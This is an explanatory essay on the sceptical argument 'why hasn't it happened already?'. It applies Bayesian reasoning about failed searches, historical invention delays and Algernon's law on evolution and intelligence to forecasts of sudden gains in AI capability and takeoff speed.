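# "Why hasn't it happened already?" as an argument about sudden gains in AI capability

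## What does the argument claim, and what counts as a jump?

"Why hasn't it happened already?" is a sceptical argument about forecasts of sudden progress. When someone predicts a large improvement, the sceptic replies that if it were possible, a long-running search for such improvements would have found it by now. People have used this argument against predictions of drugs that would make humans smarter, new machines, and very abrupt improvement in artificial intelligence (AI).

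Take the forecast that a new training method will soon make AI ten times cheaper to train. AI companies spend billions of dollars on training, and they employ large staffs of researchers whose job includes finding exactly this. So why has nobody found it? That can be a real question with a real answer (perhaps the method works only on very large models, and until last year nobody had one). As a rhetorical question it stands for something like this:

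1. A searcher has looked hard, and for a long time, for improvements of this kind. A searcher here means whatever process could have found the improvement: natural selection, a market, a research field or a population of AI systems.
2. If a large improvement had been within the searcher's reach, the searcher would probably have found it.
3. The searcher has not found it.
4. So there is probably no large improvement within the searcher's reach.
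5. So a sudden large gain is unlikely.

The argument up to step 4 is ordinary reasoning from a failed search, and it is about as strong as premise 2. For that premise to hold, the search must have favoured this kind of improvement, been able to reach it through the steps it takes, and had the means and enough separate attempts to find it. Premise 3 is also uncertain, because a company that found a tenfold saving last spring might well keep it secret.

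Step 5 holds only if the searcher's reach will not grow much in the near future, a premise that is easy to leave out. But reach does grow when a field gets a bigger computer or borrows a result from a neighboring field, and something nobody could have done two years earlier can then take an afternoon.

The argument comes in three main forms. In the evolutionary form, the searcher is natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, proposed that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". If a simple mutation greatly increased intelligence without drawbacks, it would have spread long ago, so any such mutation must have had side effects that outweighed the benefit. Yudkowsky wrote this in a guide to getting around the law, which he considered foolish to ignore but not absolute. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The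 Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, ask of any proposed enhancement why we have not already evolved to be that way. They think some proposals have a good answer.

The same argument can be made about researchers and investors instead of natural selection. It then claims that the research market is efficient, meaning that competition leaves few large, easy improvements unfound. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts this bluntly, arguing that if a trivial change could make an AI company's product ten times better, the company would make the change. AI companies have one clear advantage over natural selection in this search, because they are trying to build capable AI, whereas natural selection favoured intelligence only where it led to more surviving offspring.

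The remaining form of the argument is that AI research is about seventy years old and people make the easy discoveries first, so the ones that remain must be hard and will come slowly. This version assumes a long search and a supply of easy discoveries that isn't replenished, but it doesn't require especially able searchers. Its weakness is the word "easy", because how easy a discovery is depends on who is searching and with what tools. Bostrom and colleagues use the image of low-hanging fruit to argue the opposite. Food is now plentiful, so changes that would have required too many calories for our ancestors may be among the easiest enhancements to reach.

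### Three different conclusions

If the sceptic is right and the tenfold saving does not happen next year, there are at least three possible reasons, which people often confuse.

One is that the saving does not exist. Present methods are already close to the best possible, and the forecast is wrong for good.

Another possibility is that the saving exists but today's researchers can't get to it, perhaps because it depends on mathematics nobody has worked out or chips nobody makes. In that case the forecaster is wrong only about the date, and the gain could still come all at once when the obstacle is gone.

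Another possibility is that the saving exists and researchers will achieve it, but in small steps. Ten successive improvements of 26 per cent multiply to a factor of about ten, though none would be newsworthy on its own. The usual reason to expect this is that inventions have precursors, weaker versions that already do part of the job. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) applies this to AI. He argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make, so somebody will make it first.

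Of these conclusions, only the belief that gains come in instalments denies a jump while leaving room for enormous progress. Someone who holds it can consistently expect AI to transform the world within a few years. A long record of small savings supports this belief, but counts somewhat against the idea that no savings remain, because each saving showed that existing methods could still be made more efficient. A sceptic who shows that progress has always been gradual, and then concludes that the large gain will never come, is drawing a different conclusion from the one the evidence supports.

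### What "ten times cheaper to train" means

A large language model starts as a program with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the program guesses the next fragment of text from a huge collection, and a procedure measures how far off the guess was and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer likelier next time. This repeats trillions of times. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because compressing text with a good predictor requires storing only the information it failed to predict.

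This stage is pretraining, and its yardstick is pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For each fragment, take the probability that the model gave to the fragment that really came next, and take the logarithm. The loss is the average of those logarithms with the sign reversed:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. At one quarter, the loss is 1.39. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, which is two in the first example and four in the second.

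Reinforcement learning follows pretraining and rewards the model for doing tasks well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. He still calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss will not reflect a gain that comes entirely from reinforcement learning.

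Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method, or better data, cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If the old method needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²⁴, the gain is a factor of ten.

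The company can keep that saving, or it can run the new recipe on the full 10²⁵ FLOP. If the advantage holds at the larger size, the second option produces a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP under the old recipe. So a forecast of how much compute training will need is also a forecast of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the current acceleration in AI research.

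### A jump and a change of slope

A jump is a gain that arrives at once and equals many years of progress at the earlier rate, so its size is naturally measured in years. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of 38 technological trends by the research group AI Impacts, measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. It counts ten to a hundred years as moderate and a hundred or more as large. A lasting rise in the rate of progress is a change of slope, not a jump.

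A hypothetical measure starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, so it should reach 120 in year 10. In one scenario, it leaps to 160 that year and then goes back to gaining 2 points a year. In the other, it reaches 120 as expected but gains 10 points a year from then on.

| Year | Old trend | Jump in year 10 | Change of slope from year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| 10 | 120 | 160 | 120 |
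| 11 | 122 | 162 | 130 |
| 15 | 130 | 170 | 170 |
| 20 | 140 | 180 | 220 |

The leap is 40 points above trend, or 20 years of progress at the trend rate. By year 15 the two histories have reached the same level, and by year 20 the one with the steeper slope is far ahead, although no single year brought a dramatic gain.

With sparse data, a change of slope can look like a jump. Somebody who measured only in years 9 and 15 would see 118 and then 170 in both of the table's histories. That is 26 years of progress in 6 years, so they would record a 20-year jump in both.

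Measuring jumps in years of progress makes a threshold harder to reach when a field moves fast. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Tom Davidson, who built a model of how quickly AI might automate the economy, estimated that AI's software efficiency roughly doubles each year. At that rate, the tenfold saving amounts to a little over three years of progress, and a new method would have to cut compute by a factor of about a thousand to reach even the ten-year mark. A critic could therefore be right that nothing in AI has jumped by historical standards, even when a single invention brings three years of progress at once. That is a lot in this field, so it would be a mistake to let the ten-year threshold decide what deserves attention.

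The size of a jump also depends on which trend is fitted to the past data. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it. The ship came about 400 years early compared with a linear or exponential trend. But the warships used to set the trend had been growing faster and faster, along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, so the jump did not start a new growth trend.

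Land speed records show that progress can speed up sharply without a jump. When AI Impacts treated the records as one linear trend, none came more than ten years early, yet the pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars. But Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon after.

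Telling the two apart is currently a practical problem. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI has published for its models since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

That looks like a change of slope. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the same points mostly to a backlog. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then two years of research produced results at the same time, and the company followed with a few quick increases in scale. If gw is right, the curve should flatten once the backlog is gone, whereas it should stay steep if something lasting has changed. Less than a year of data from one company is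 too little to tell which is the case.

Even a trend with a constant growth rate can feel like a jump to the people living through it. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, but the year it rises from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

It is also hard to say whether the first step in a new trend counts as a jump, since any measure that starts at zero has to leave zero at some point. The first aeroplane that could fly is an example. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such first steps separately from jumps in an ongoing trend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can.) Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether its next large advance will continue an existing trend or start a new one.

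### Why forecasters care

If large gains come through precursors, people can first test weaker systems that fall a little short of human ability, and governments can examine them before having to act. Astral Codex Ten argues that if a gain comes as a jump, conventional wisdom may still put transformative AI thirty years away when it arrives, and the methods for keeping it safe must be ready beforehand, without trial and error.

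When the slope of progress steepens, weaker systems still arrive before stronger ones, but with less time between them. If each generation of models used to arrive a year before the next, a slope seven times as steep would cut that warning to about seven weeks.

This is the core of the dispute over fast and slow takeoff. Takeoff is AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Yudkowsky expects it to be sudden, while Christiano thinks it more likely that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The label "slow" can mislead. AI Impacts notes that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reserves it for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, but Christiano's slow takeoff could be over in a few years.

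Davidson dislikes the word for the same reason. In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but too steep to ski.

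## How much does a failed search tell us?

Someone has lost their keys and thinks the keys are equally likely to be in the flat or at the office. They search the flat for an hour and find nothing. How likely is it now that the keys are in the flat?

It depends on how good the search was. Call p the probability, before the search, that the thing exists (here, that the keys are in the flat). Call q the chance that the search would have found it if it did. The chance that the keys are there and the search misses them is p(1 − q). The chance that they were never there is 1 − p. These are the only ways to end up with no keys, and they add up to 1 − pq. So the probability that the thing exists, after a failed search, is:

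p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, applied to a search that found nothing. Suppose p = 0.5. If the hour's search had a 90 per cent chance of finding keys that were there (q = 0.9), the probability that they are there despite the failed search is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. If the search was only a glance round the living room, with q = 0.3, the probability is 0.35/0.85, or about 41 per cent.

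The same calculation is quicker in odds, because a failed search just multiplies the odds that the thing exists by 1 − q. With q = 0.9, even odds become 1 to 10, but odds of 9 to 1 in favour become 0.9 to 1, which is still a probability of 47 per cent. Two people who agree on how good a search was can therefore still disagree about whether the thing exists, because they started with different odds.

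The formula also shows that, despite the saying, absence of evidence is evidence of absence. If a search had any chance of succeeding, its failure lowers the probability, though perhaps by very little. Philosophers mostly argue about when the drop is big enough to rely on. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* describes a common view that absence counts when finding evidence was highly expected, which here means a high q. Brewer objects that geologists who study the distant past use absence of evidence even though they seldom expect to find much. Brewer thinks they are right to, because the absence leads them to related hypotheses they can investigate. In the same way, asking "why hasn't it happened already?" can lead people to investigate what prevented it, even when a low q makes the question a poor refutation.

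### A hundred attempts and one shared obstacle

A research field makes many attempts, and it is tempting to think that enough of them must settle the matter. Suppose that a hundred laboratories look for a catalyst that would make fertiliser more cheaply, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. Write s for that chance and n for the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − s)ⁿ, so:

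q = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 0.05 and n = 100, q is 99.4 per cent. Starting from p = 0.5, the probability that the catalyst exists falls to about 0.6 per cent, and most people would consider the question settled.

Now suppose that all the laboratories buy their solvent from the same supplier, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it contains an impurity that ruins the catalyst. Write c for the chance of an obstacle like this, one that blocks every attempt at once:

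q = (1 − c)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

With c = 0.2, q drops to about 80 per cent, and the chance that the catalyst exists after the same hundred failures is 17 per cent, nearly thirty times the earlier figure.

| Failed attempts | Chance it exists, no shared obstacle | Chance it exists, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.5% | 40.4% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0% | 16.7% |

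Nine hundred more laboratories hardly change the right-hand column. They would all be using the same solvent.

Of 10,000 hypothetical research fields in this position, 5,000 have no catalyst to find. In another 1,000, the catalyst exists but the solvent is bad, so every attempt fails. In the remaining 4,000, the catalyst exists and the solvent is clean, and researchers miss the catalyst a hundred times in a row in only about 24. Researchers therefore find nothing in about 6,024 fields, although the catalyst exists in about 1,024 of them. In 98 per cent of those 1,024, they missed it because the solvent was bad.

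Then the supplier changes its process, and the solvent changes with it. In a field where the catalyst exists, a new run of attempts is more likely than not to succeed by the fourteenth try. If the hundred failures took ten years, fourteen tries at the same pace would take about seventeen months. Across all fields, including those with no catalyst, the chance of finding one in the next twenty attempts is now about 11 per cent, compared with a quarter of 1 per cent if the solvent had stayed the same.

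A long run of failures can therefore come just before a jump. Ten years of failed attempts look the same whether the catalyst is impossible or the solvent is bad, so someone who watches only the results has no warning, but might get some by also watching the solvent supplier.

The search for Air France Flight AF 447 is a real example. The airliner crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and each of its two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have sent out a sound signal under water. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain how they later assessed what the failure to hear those beacons meant. They gave each beacon an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash, and the ships' sensors a 90 per cent chance of picking up a working beacon nearby. If the beacons survived or failed independently, ships passing close by would detect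 at least one with probability 0.92. If the crash would either spare both or destroy both, the probability was 0.72. The team settled on a probability of 0.77.

They also had to account for aircraft and ships seeing no debris for almost six days after the crash. They thought this so unlikely that they set by hand a 0.7 probability (c = 0.7) that the search had been ineffective for most of that time, for reasons they did not know.

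The analysts' main map of where the wreck of Air France Flight 447 might be took every failed search into account. They still had doubts about the beacons, so they drew another map that assumed neither had worked. The wreck turned out to lie in a high-probability area on that second map. After nearly two years of failure, the 2011 search found it within a week, in an area where ships had already listened thoroughly for the beacons. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal.

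Nobody doubted that the aircraft existed, so a failed search could only shift probability from one part of the seabed to another. Stone and colleagues write that it would have been better to treat beacon failure as another unknown and revise its probability along with the location. The same lesson applies to the catalyst example, where a fifth of all the fields had bad solvent at the start, but a third of the fields that ended with nothing did. A long run of failures should make people more suspicious of how they are searching, as well as less hopeful.

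### What makes a search count

A failed search is strong evidence when the searcher wanted the thing, could reach it by its own steps, had the means, made enough independent attempts, and would have left a visible result. When one searcher lacked the wish, the route or the means, the others usually did too, so those three conditions mostly bear on c. All five are easier to judge for inventions that could have come earlier. The economist Alex Tabarrok's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (Marginal Revolution, 2010) gives the example of randomised clinical trials, which Aristotle or one of his students could have started.

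Inventors put wheels on luggage long before many customers wanted them, so the absence of wheels from luggage shops in 1950 was poor evidence about whether wheels worked. Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024) corrects the popular story that people overlooked this obvious idea until after the Moon landing. American inventors were exploring wheels for heavy trunks in the first half of the nineteenth century, and several patented cylindrical trunks that travellers could roll along. Others patented wheeled suitcases in the middle of the twentieth century. Hardly anybody made or bought them, because porters carried the bags and men thought it manly to carry their own. Demand grew as more women travelled alone and airports became larger. Smithsonian Magazine points out that a long flight can involve half a mile of walking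 at a large airport. Even Bernard Sadow's 1972 patent, the first to attract wide interest, was for a top-heavy case that was hard to turn.

A searcher's reach depends on the steps it takes. Suppose a baker changes one thing at a time and keeps the change only if the next cake is better. If the best cake needs both more liquid and a longer bake, and either change alone makes the cake worse, the baker will never find it, even after a lifetime of daily baking. Natural selection works under a severe form of this restriction. People can escape it by planning two changes together, if they think to.

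Sometimes searchers want the right thing and look in the right place, but fail because a necessary part doesn't exist yet. Powered flight needed a light, powerful engine, and such engines appeared around 1880. Tabarrok's sequel, Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), puts the earliest feasible date for an aeroplane in the late 1880s, so the Wright brothers were not very late in 1903. Every failed powered aeroplane before 1880 was therefore very weak evidence against flight. The telegraph also had to wait, in its case for the theory of electromagnetism, and The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, notes that it arrived very soon after physicists worked out that theory.

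The history of the bicycle shows why independent attempts are the hardest to count. Jason Crawford (2019), who writes The Roots of Progress, traces human-powered vehicles back to the early 1400s, when the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a carriage that its driver would move by pulling on a loop of rope. A French book of 1696 proposed a carriage with one person to steer and another to work the treadles. Jean-Pierre Blanchard built one that travelled from Paris to Versailles, and an American mechanic was still working on the problem in 1804. For centuries, inventors modelled their machines on the horse-drawn carriage rather than on the horse and rider, and Crawford can't say why. He presumes that the machines failed because they were too big and heavy. Karl von Drais also began with four wheels, in 1813, but in 1817 he built a wooden two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with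 the feet, and it reached 12 miles an hour. Because the earlier inventors had all started from the carriage, their four centuries of effort were closer to one repeated attempt than to many independent ones.

Moving on from carriage-like designs did not immediately produce the modern bicycle. Pedals were in use by the 1860s, the first commercially successful model with a chain came in 1885, and air-filled tyres came in 1888. Crawford thinks a bicycle that would sell probably also needed better metalworking and rubber. When several obstacles have to be removed one after another, progress is gradual. The catalyst example produces a jump only because it has a single obstacle.

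The number of people who practise a craft is also a poor measure of how many have tried to improve it. Crawford quotes the economic historian Anton Howes on the flying shuttle, which John Kay invented in 1733 to speed up weaving. Kay added "some wood and some string" to a craft that millions of skilled workers had practised for some five thousand years. The delay would be almost impossible to explain if all those weavers had been experimenting, but they were just weaving. Howes's explanation is that people often fail to innovate because it never occurs to them to try.

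The sceptic's question can itself reduce the number of attempts. Marginal Revolution observes that an idea behind its time, meaning one that was possible much earlier, has to survive the objection "if this is so great why hasn't it been done before?" The objection is easy to answer for an idea that has only just become possible. Suppose ten researchers each think of the same method and drop it because they assume somebody must have tried it. An eleventh, finding nothing in print, may well conclude that others tried it and failed, when none of the ten tried it.

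Crawford believes that delays of several decades have become much rarer because several funded teams now quickly pursue anything that looks possible. That is a good reason to think q is higher for a modern research field than it was for eighteenth-century weaving. Additional teams raise q less when they all face the same obstacle, unless some of them work differently from the rest.

Finally, a search can succeed without anybody else hearing of it. In the seventeenth century, a common way to deliver a baby in a difficult birth was with hooks fastened in its head. Phillips recounts in *Men-Midwives of the past* that the Chamberlen family had invented the midwifery forceps and kept them secret, and that Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 hoping to sell the secret. Anyone who argued that year that a better instrument must be impossible, because none had appeared, would have been wrong. Distance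 can also hide a result. Hanaoka Seishū was operating under general anaesthesia in Japan in 1804, according to *Gastroenterological surgery in Japan*, 38 years before Crawford Long gave the first ether anaesthetic. And Clifford Cocks developed an early form of public-key cryptography for British intelligence in the early 1970s, but his work became widely known only in 1997.

To allow for secrecy, we multiply q by the chance that a find would have become known. With p = 0.5, q = 0.9 and an even chance that a find would be kept secret, the probability that the thing exists is about 35 per cent instead of 9 per cent. More than four fifths of that 35 per cent comes from the possibility that somebody has already found it and kept it secret.

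### Existing and arriving next year

"It probably exists" and "someone will probably find it next year" are different forecasts, and a failed search can push them in opposite directions. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine looking for a letter. There is an 80 per cent chance that it is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. As the drawers turn out empty, the letter is less and less likely to be in the desk, but more and more likely to be in the next drawer:

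| Empty drawers so far | Chance it is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Cut the Knot, a mathematics website, gives the middle column as (8 − n)/(10 − n) after n empty drawers. The formula comes from treating the missing 20 per cent as two extra drawers that nobody can open. Of the 61 students whom Falk and colleagues tested, only 12 saw that the chance in the middle column falls while the other rises, and none got the numbers right.

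The chance for the next drawer rises because there are only eight drawers and nobody opens one twice. The hundred laboratories all draw from the same pool of ideas, and each has the same 5 per cent chance if there is no shared obstacle, so both forecasts fall with each failure. Allowing for a possible obstacle, the next attempt has a 2.5 per cent chance of success at the start, 1.3 per cent after twenty failures and 0.03 per cent after a hundred. A team working through a fixed list of compounds is like someone opening the drawers, and can reasonably become more hopeful about the next compound near the end of the list. A field waiting for somebody to have a new idea is more like the laboratories.

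The chance of success next year is the chance that the thing exists, given the failures so far, times the chance that next year's search would find it if it exists. While the solvent stays bad, we can consistently give the catalyst a 17 per cent chance of existing and next year's search almost no chance of finding it.

The fact that a company is still searching does not by itself show that there is something to find. Even a company that dislikes wasting money may be behaving sensibly if it is still paying for a fruitless search after thirty years. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who chooses in each period which of several projects to fund, when only one of them can lead to success. In this model, if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, and there is a positive probability that it never will.

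### Asking only about things nobody has found

People ask why something hasn't happened already only when it is still missing, so nobody asks this about the aeroplane. This means that in every case where someone asks the question, the search has failed. Does that make the failure worthless as evidence?

A failed search is still evidence against a proposal, even if we only consider proposals that the search didn't find. Suppose that half of 1,000 proposed improvements are possible, and that a search finds 90 per cent of the possible ones (q = 0.9). The search finds 450 and leaves 550, of which 50 are possible. Anyone who picks from the leftovers is bound to pick a proposal that the search didn't find, but the chance that it is possible is still 50 in 550, or about 9 per cent, which matches the formula.

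It is a mistake to count the failed search twice. The p in the formula describes all 1,000 proposals, including the 450 that succeeded and are no longer called proposals. A sceptic who looks only at the ideas that haven't yet succeeded might notice that about one in eleven is good, use that as p, and then discount it again for the failed search. The result is 1 per cent, about nine times too low.

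Collections of late inventions have the opposite fault. They include the bicycle and the flying shuttle but leave out inventions that came promptly and ideas that never worked. The writer Brian Potter has tried to correct for part of this by using the AI model Claude to estimate when each of a wide range of inventions first became feasible. Marginal Revolution reports that most came quite soon after they became possible. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning came quite late.

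That is the best evidence here for the sceptic, because it suggests that q is usually high once an invention becomes feasible. But it covers only things that somebody eventually invented. Something that has been possible since 1950 but that nobody has thought of yet can't be on the list, even though its delay is still growing.

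## Why has evolution not already made people smarter?

Algernon's law is persuasive because natural selection has run for longer and made more attempts than any human search. Every child carries a few dozen new mutations, so over thousands of generations natural selection has tested a great many small changes to the brain.

Yudkowsky named the law after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. He argues that the human brain grew quickly and recently in evolutionary terms, so most of its mechanisms are young, and few depend on one another so tightly that further change would be difficult. Yet the big improvements seem to have stopped. He concludes that the brain is at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, so he expects any simple, major boost to intelligence to do harm elsewhere. The argument is weak because the brain's youth, which may make further improvement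 easier, also means that selection has had less time to find improvements.

Yudkowsky mainly suggests that the harm comes from one ability growing by taking neurons from another. His favourite natural example is hyperlexia, in which children read words far ahead of their age but struggle with spoken language and social contact. Hyperlexia fits the law, but people notice such conditions because they combine a gift with a difficulty, so these cases can't show how often gifts occur without one.

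Some trade-offs would exist whatever the brain was made of. More focus, for example, helps only people who have too little of it. Suppose someone picks berries from bushes that are five minutes' walk apart. One minute at a bush yields 45 berries, three minutes yield 83, and nine minutes yield 99. Counting the walk, that is 7.5, 10.4 and 7.1 berries a minute. A pill that tripled everyone's persistence would help people who used to leave after one minute and hurt those who used to leave after three.

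According to *What is Algernon's Law?*, the writer Gwern calls this the Algernon Argument. Gwern used it to explain why most supplements that promise a sharper mind disappoint. If a pill works by raising the level of a chemical the body already makes, a small mutation could probably have had the same effect, so we should wonder why no such mutation spread. This is a weaker reason to doubt a pill that supplies something the body can't make.

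The law "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident", Yudkowsky wrote.

### Answering the challenge

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) introduced the evolutionary optimality challenge, a test that asks why we have not already evolved a proposed enhancement. The paper describes three kinds of good answer.

One explanation is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and 60 per cent in newborns. That was a serious burden for people who were often short of food. A baby's head also had to fit through a birth canal that walking upright kept narrow. Food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans, so a treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth might have been harmful then and useful now.

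A larger brain would probably not produce a jump in intelligence. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and mental ability at about 0.4, so size accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in ability between people. They are also more cautious about drugs that keep people awake. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now that food is cheap, but it has other functions that biologists don't fully understand.

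Another answer is value discordance, meaning that what we want differs from what leaves the most descendants. Contraception is the clearest example. Many people want to be able to turn off their fertility, but selection didn't favour that ability because it would tend to reduce the number of descendants. This answer requires some idea of how the trait we want would have reduced reproduction. If nobody can say why better memory would have left our ancestors with fewer children, the reason might be a side effect that we would hate too. Researchers who engineered mice to have better memories found that the mice were also more sensitive to pain.

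The remaining answer is that natural selection couldn't produce the trait, however useful it would have been. No animal has diamond teeth or a silicon chip in its head. Bostrom and Sandberg add that this answer works only if selection couldn't have reached the same result by any route, including ones different from our method. If it could have, we still have to explain why the trait didn't evolve.

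The philosophers Powell and Buchanan objected that the approach assumes evolution produces optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution only makes the test too strict, so a proposal that passes is all the safer. That is a good reply for somebody deciding whether to take a pill, since wrongly rejecting one does little harm, but it doesn't help a forecaster, for whom underestimating the chance of a large gain is as bad a mistake as overestimating it.

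### Why selection stops short of the best design

Natural selection gets stuck in the same way as the baker who changes one thing at a time. Biologists often picture an animal's possible designs as a landscape where height represents the expected number of surviving offspring. A local optimum is a hilltop, and a population tends to stay there if every route to a higher hill first goes down through a "fitness valley".

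The human appendix may be an example. It easily becomes infected, and before surgery and antibiotics the infection often killed, so people might have been better off without one. But Bostrom and Sandberg report that a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected than a larger one, so shrinking it gradually would have raised the risk of infection before eliminating it.

Suppose that crossing a valley to an improvement requires two particular mutations, each harmful alone and each appearing once in a hundred million births. Both will appear together about once in 10¹⁶ births, which is tens of thousands of times the number of people who have ever lived. The wait is shorter if the first mutation is only slightly harmful, because it may persist until the second appears in one of its carriers. A genetic engineer could make both changes at once, which is why Yudkowsky proposed packages of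 changes that compensate for one another.

Selection is also slow when an advantage is small. In the simplest model, a mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage has its odds multiplied by 1.001 in each generation. Going from one gene copy in 10,000 to half of all copies then takes

ln(9,999) / ln(1.001) ≈ 9,200 generations.

Bostrom and Sandberg give the same figure, which comes to 230,000 years at 25 years a generation. They call the mutation recessive, but a mutation that helps only people with two copies would take about a thousand times longer. Most helpful mutations die out in the early generations, when a few unlucky deaths can eliminate them. A mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage survives this period only about once in 500 appearances.

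Slowness explains the absence of small improvements better than the absence of large ones. For a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage, Bostrom and Sandberg's figure falls to 2,300 years. So if a simple mutation had greatly raised both intelligence and the number of surviving children, slowness would be a poor explanation for its absence.

Slow selection also leaves harmful mutations in place, a burden biologists call the mutation load. If a mutation reduces its carriers' expected number of children by 0.1 per cent, selection takes about 700 generations, or more than 17,000 years, to halve its frequency. New mutations keep arriving in the meantime, so everybody carries some. Removing those that affect the brain might make a person smarter with no hidden drawback, which would be an exception to the idea that every gain has one. This would not be simple, because it would mean correcting a great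 many genes that each have a tiny effect.

Mutation load may also explain why different mental abilities tend to rise together across people, a pattern the blogger Kaura points out in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. If abilities trade off, we might expect one to fall as another rises, but a person with fewer harmful mutations could be better at everything. Trade-offs could still exist, just as an engineer on a fixed budget may have to give up speed for comfort even though expensive cars have more of both.

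The word "major" in Algernon's law also matters, because small changes from a local optimum reduce fitness very little. Suppose that the reduction grows with the square of the change, and that raising some mental trait by one point would have reduced our ancestors' expected number of children by 0.01 per cent. Raising it by ten points would then have reduced that number by 1 per cent. The disadvantage of a small enhancement might therefore be too small to notice, even if the brain is exactly at a local optimum.

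### An argument against penicillin

*What is Algernon's Law?* criticizes people for switching between versions of the law. Some apply it only to intelligence and some to every biological enhancement, and some treat it as strict while others treat it as a rough guide. The loosest version is that evolution would already have provided anything useful, which would have ruled out penicillin, spectacles, writing and the car.

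The loose version of the argument fails because it ignores the limits on what natural selection can produce. Human cells have never made penicillin, and small improvements to the human body could never add up to a car. The essay gives the example of iodised salt, which has greatly improved public health. Iodine is a chemical element, so no mutation could enable a body to make it. Still, iodised salt mostly prevents a deficiency, and raising a well-nourished brain above its normal level may be much harder.

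The essay also cites the negative correlation between IQ and fertility as proof that improvement and evolutionary fitness are different things. This is reasonable evidence about modern societies, where people can choose how many children to have. But Algernon's law is about the hunter-gatherers whose brains we inherited, and the correlation is poor evidence about them.

The argument is a good reason to doubt a proposed improvement in intelligence only if a few mutations could have produced it, it would have helped our ancestors in the conditions they lived in, and it would have left them with more descendants. Changes to a computer meet almost none of these conditions.

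### From brains to machines

Yudkowsky himself listed high-speed computers, and more storage than the genome has, among the resources that evolution lacked. He can therefore believe in Algernon's law and also expect a sudden takeoff in AI without contradicting himself. The main differences are these:

| Limit on the human brain | Position of a computer |
|---|---|
| The brain takes about a fifth of the body's energy, and our ancestors were often short of food | Electricity is expensive, but a company can buy more |
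| A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal | Engineers can fill a building with chips |
| The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second | Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second |
| Selection adds only a few bits of information to the genome in each generation | Engineers can copy everything that a trained model has learned |

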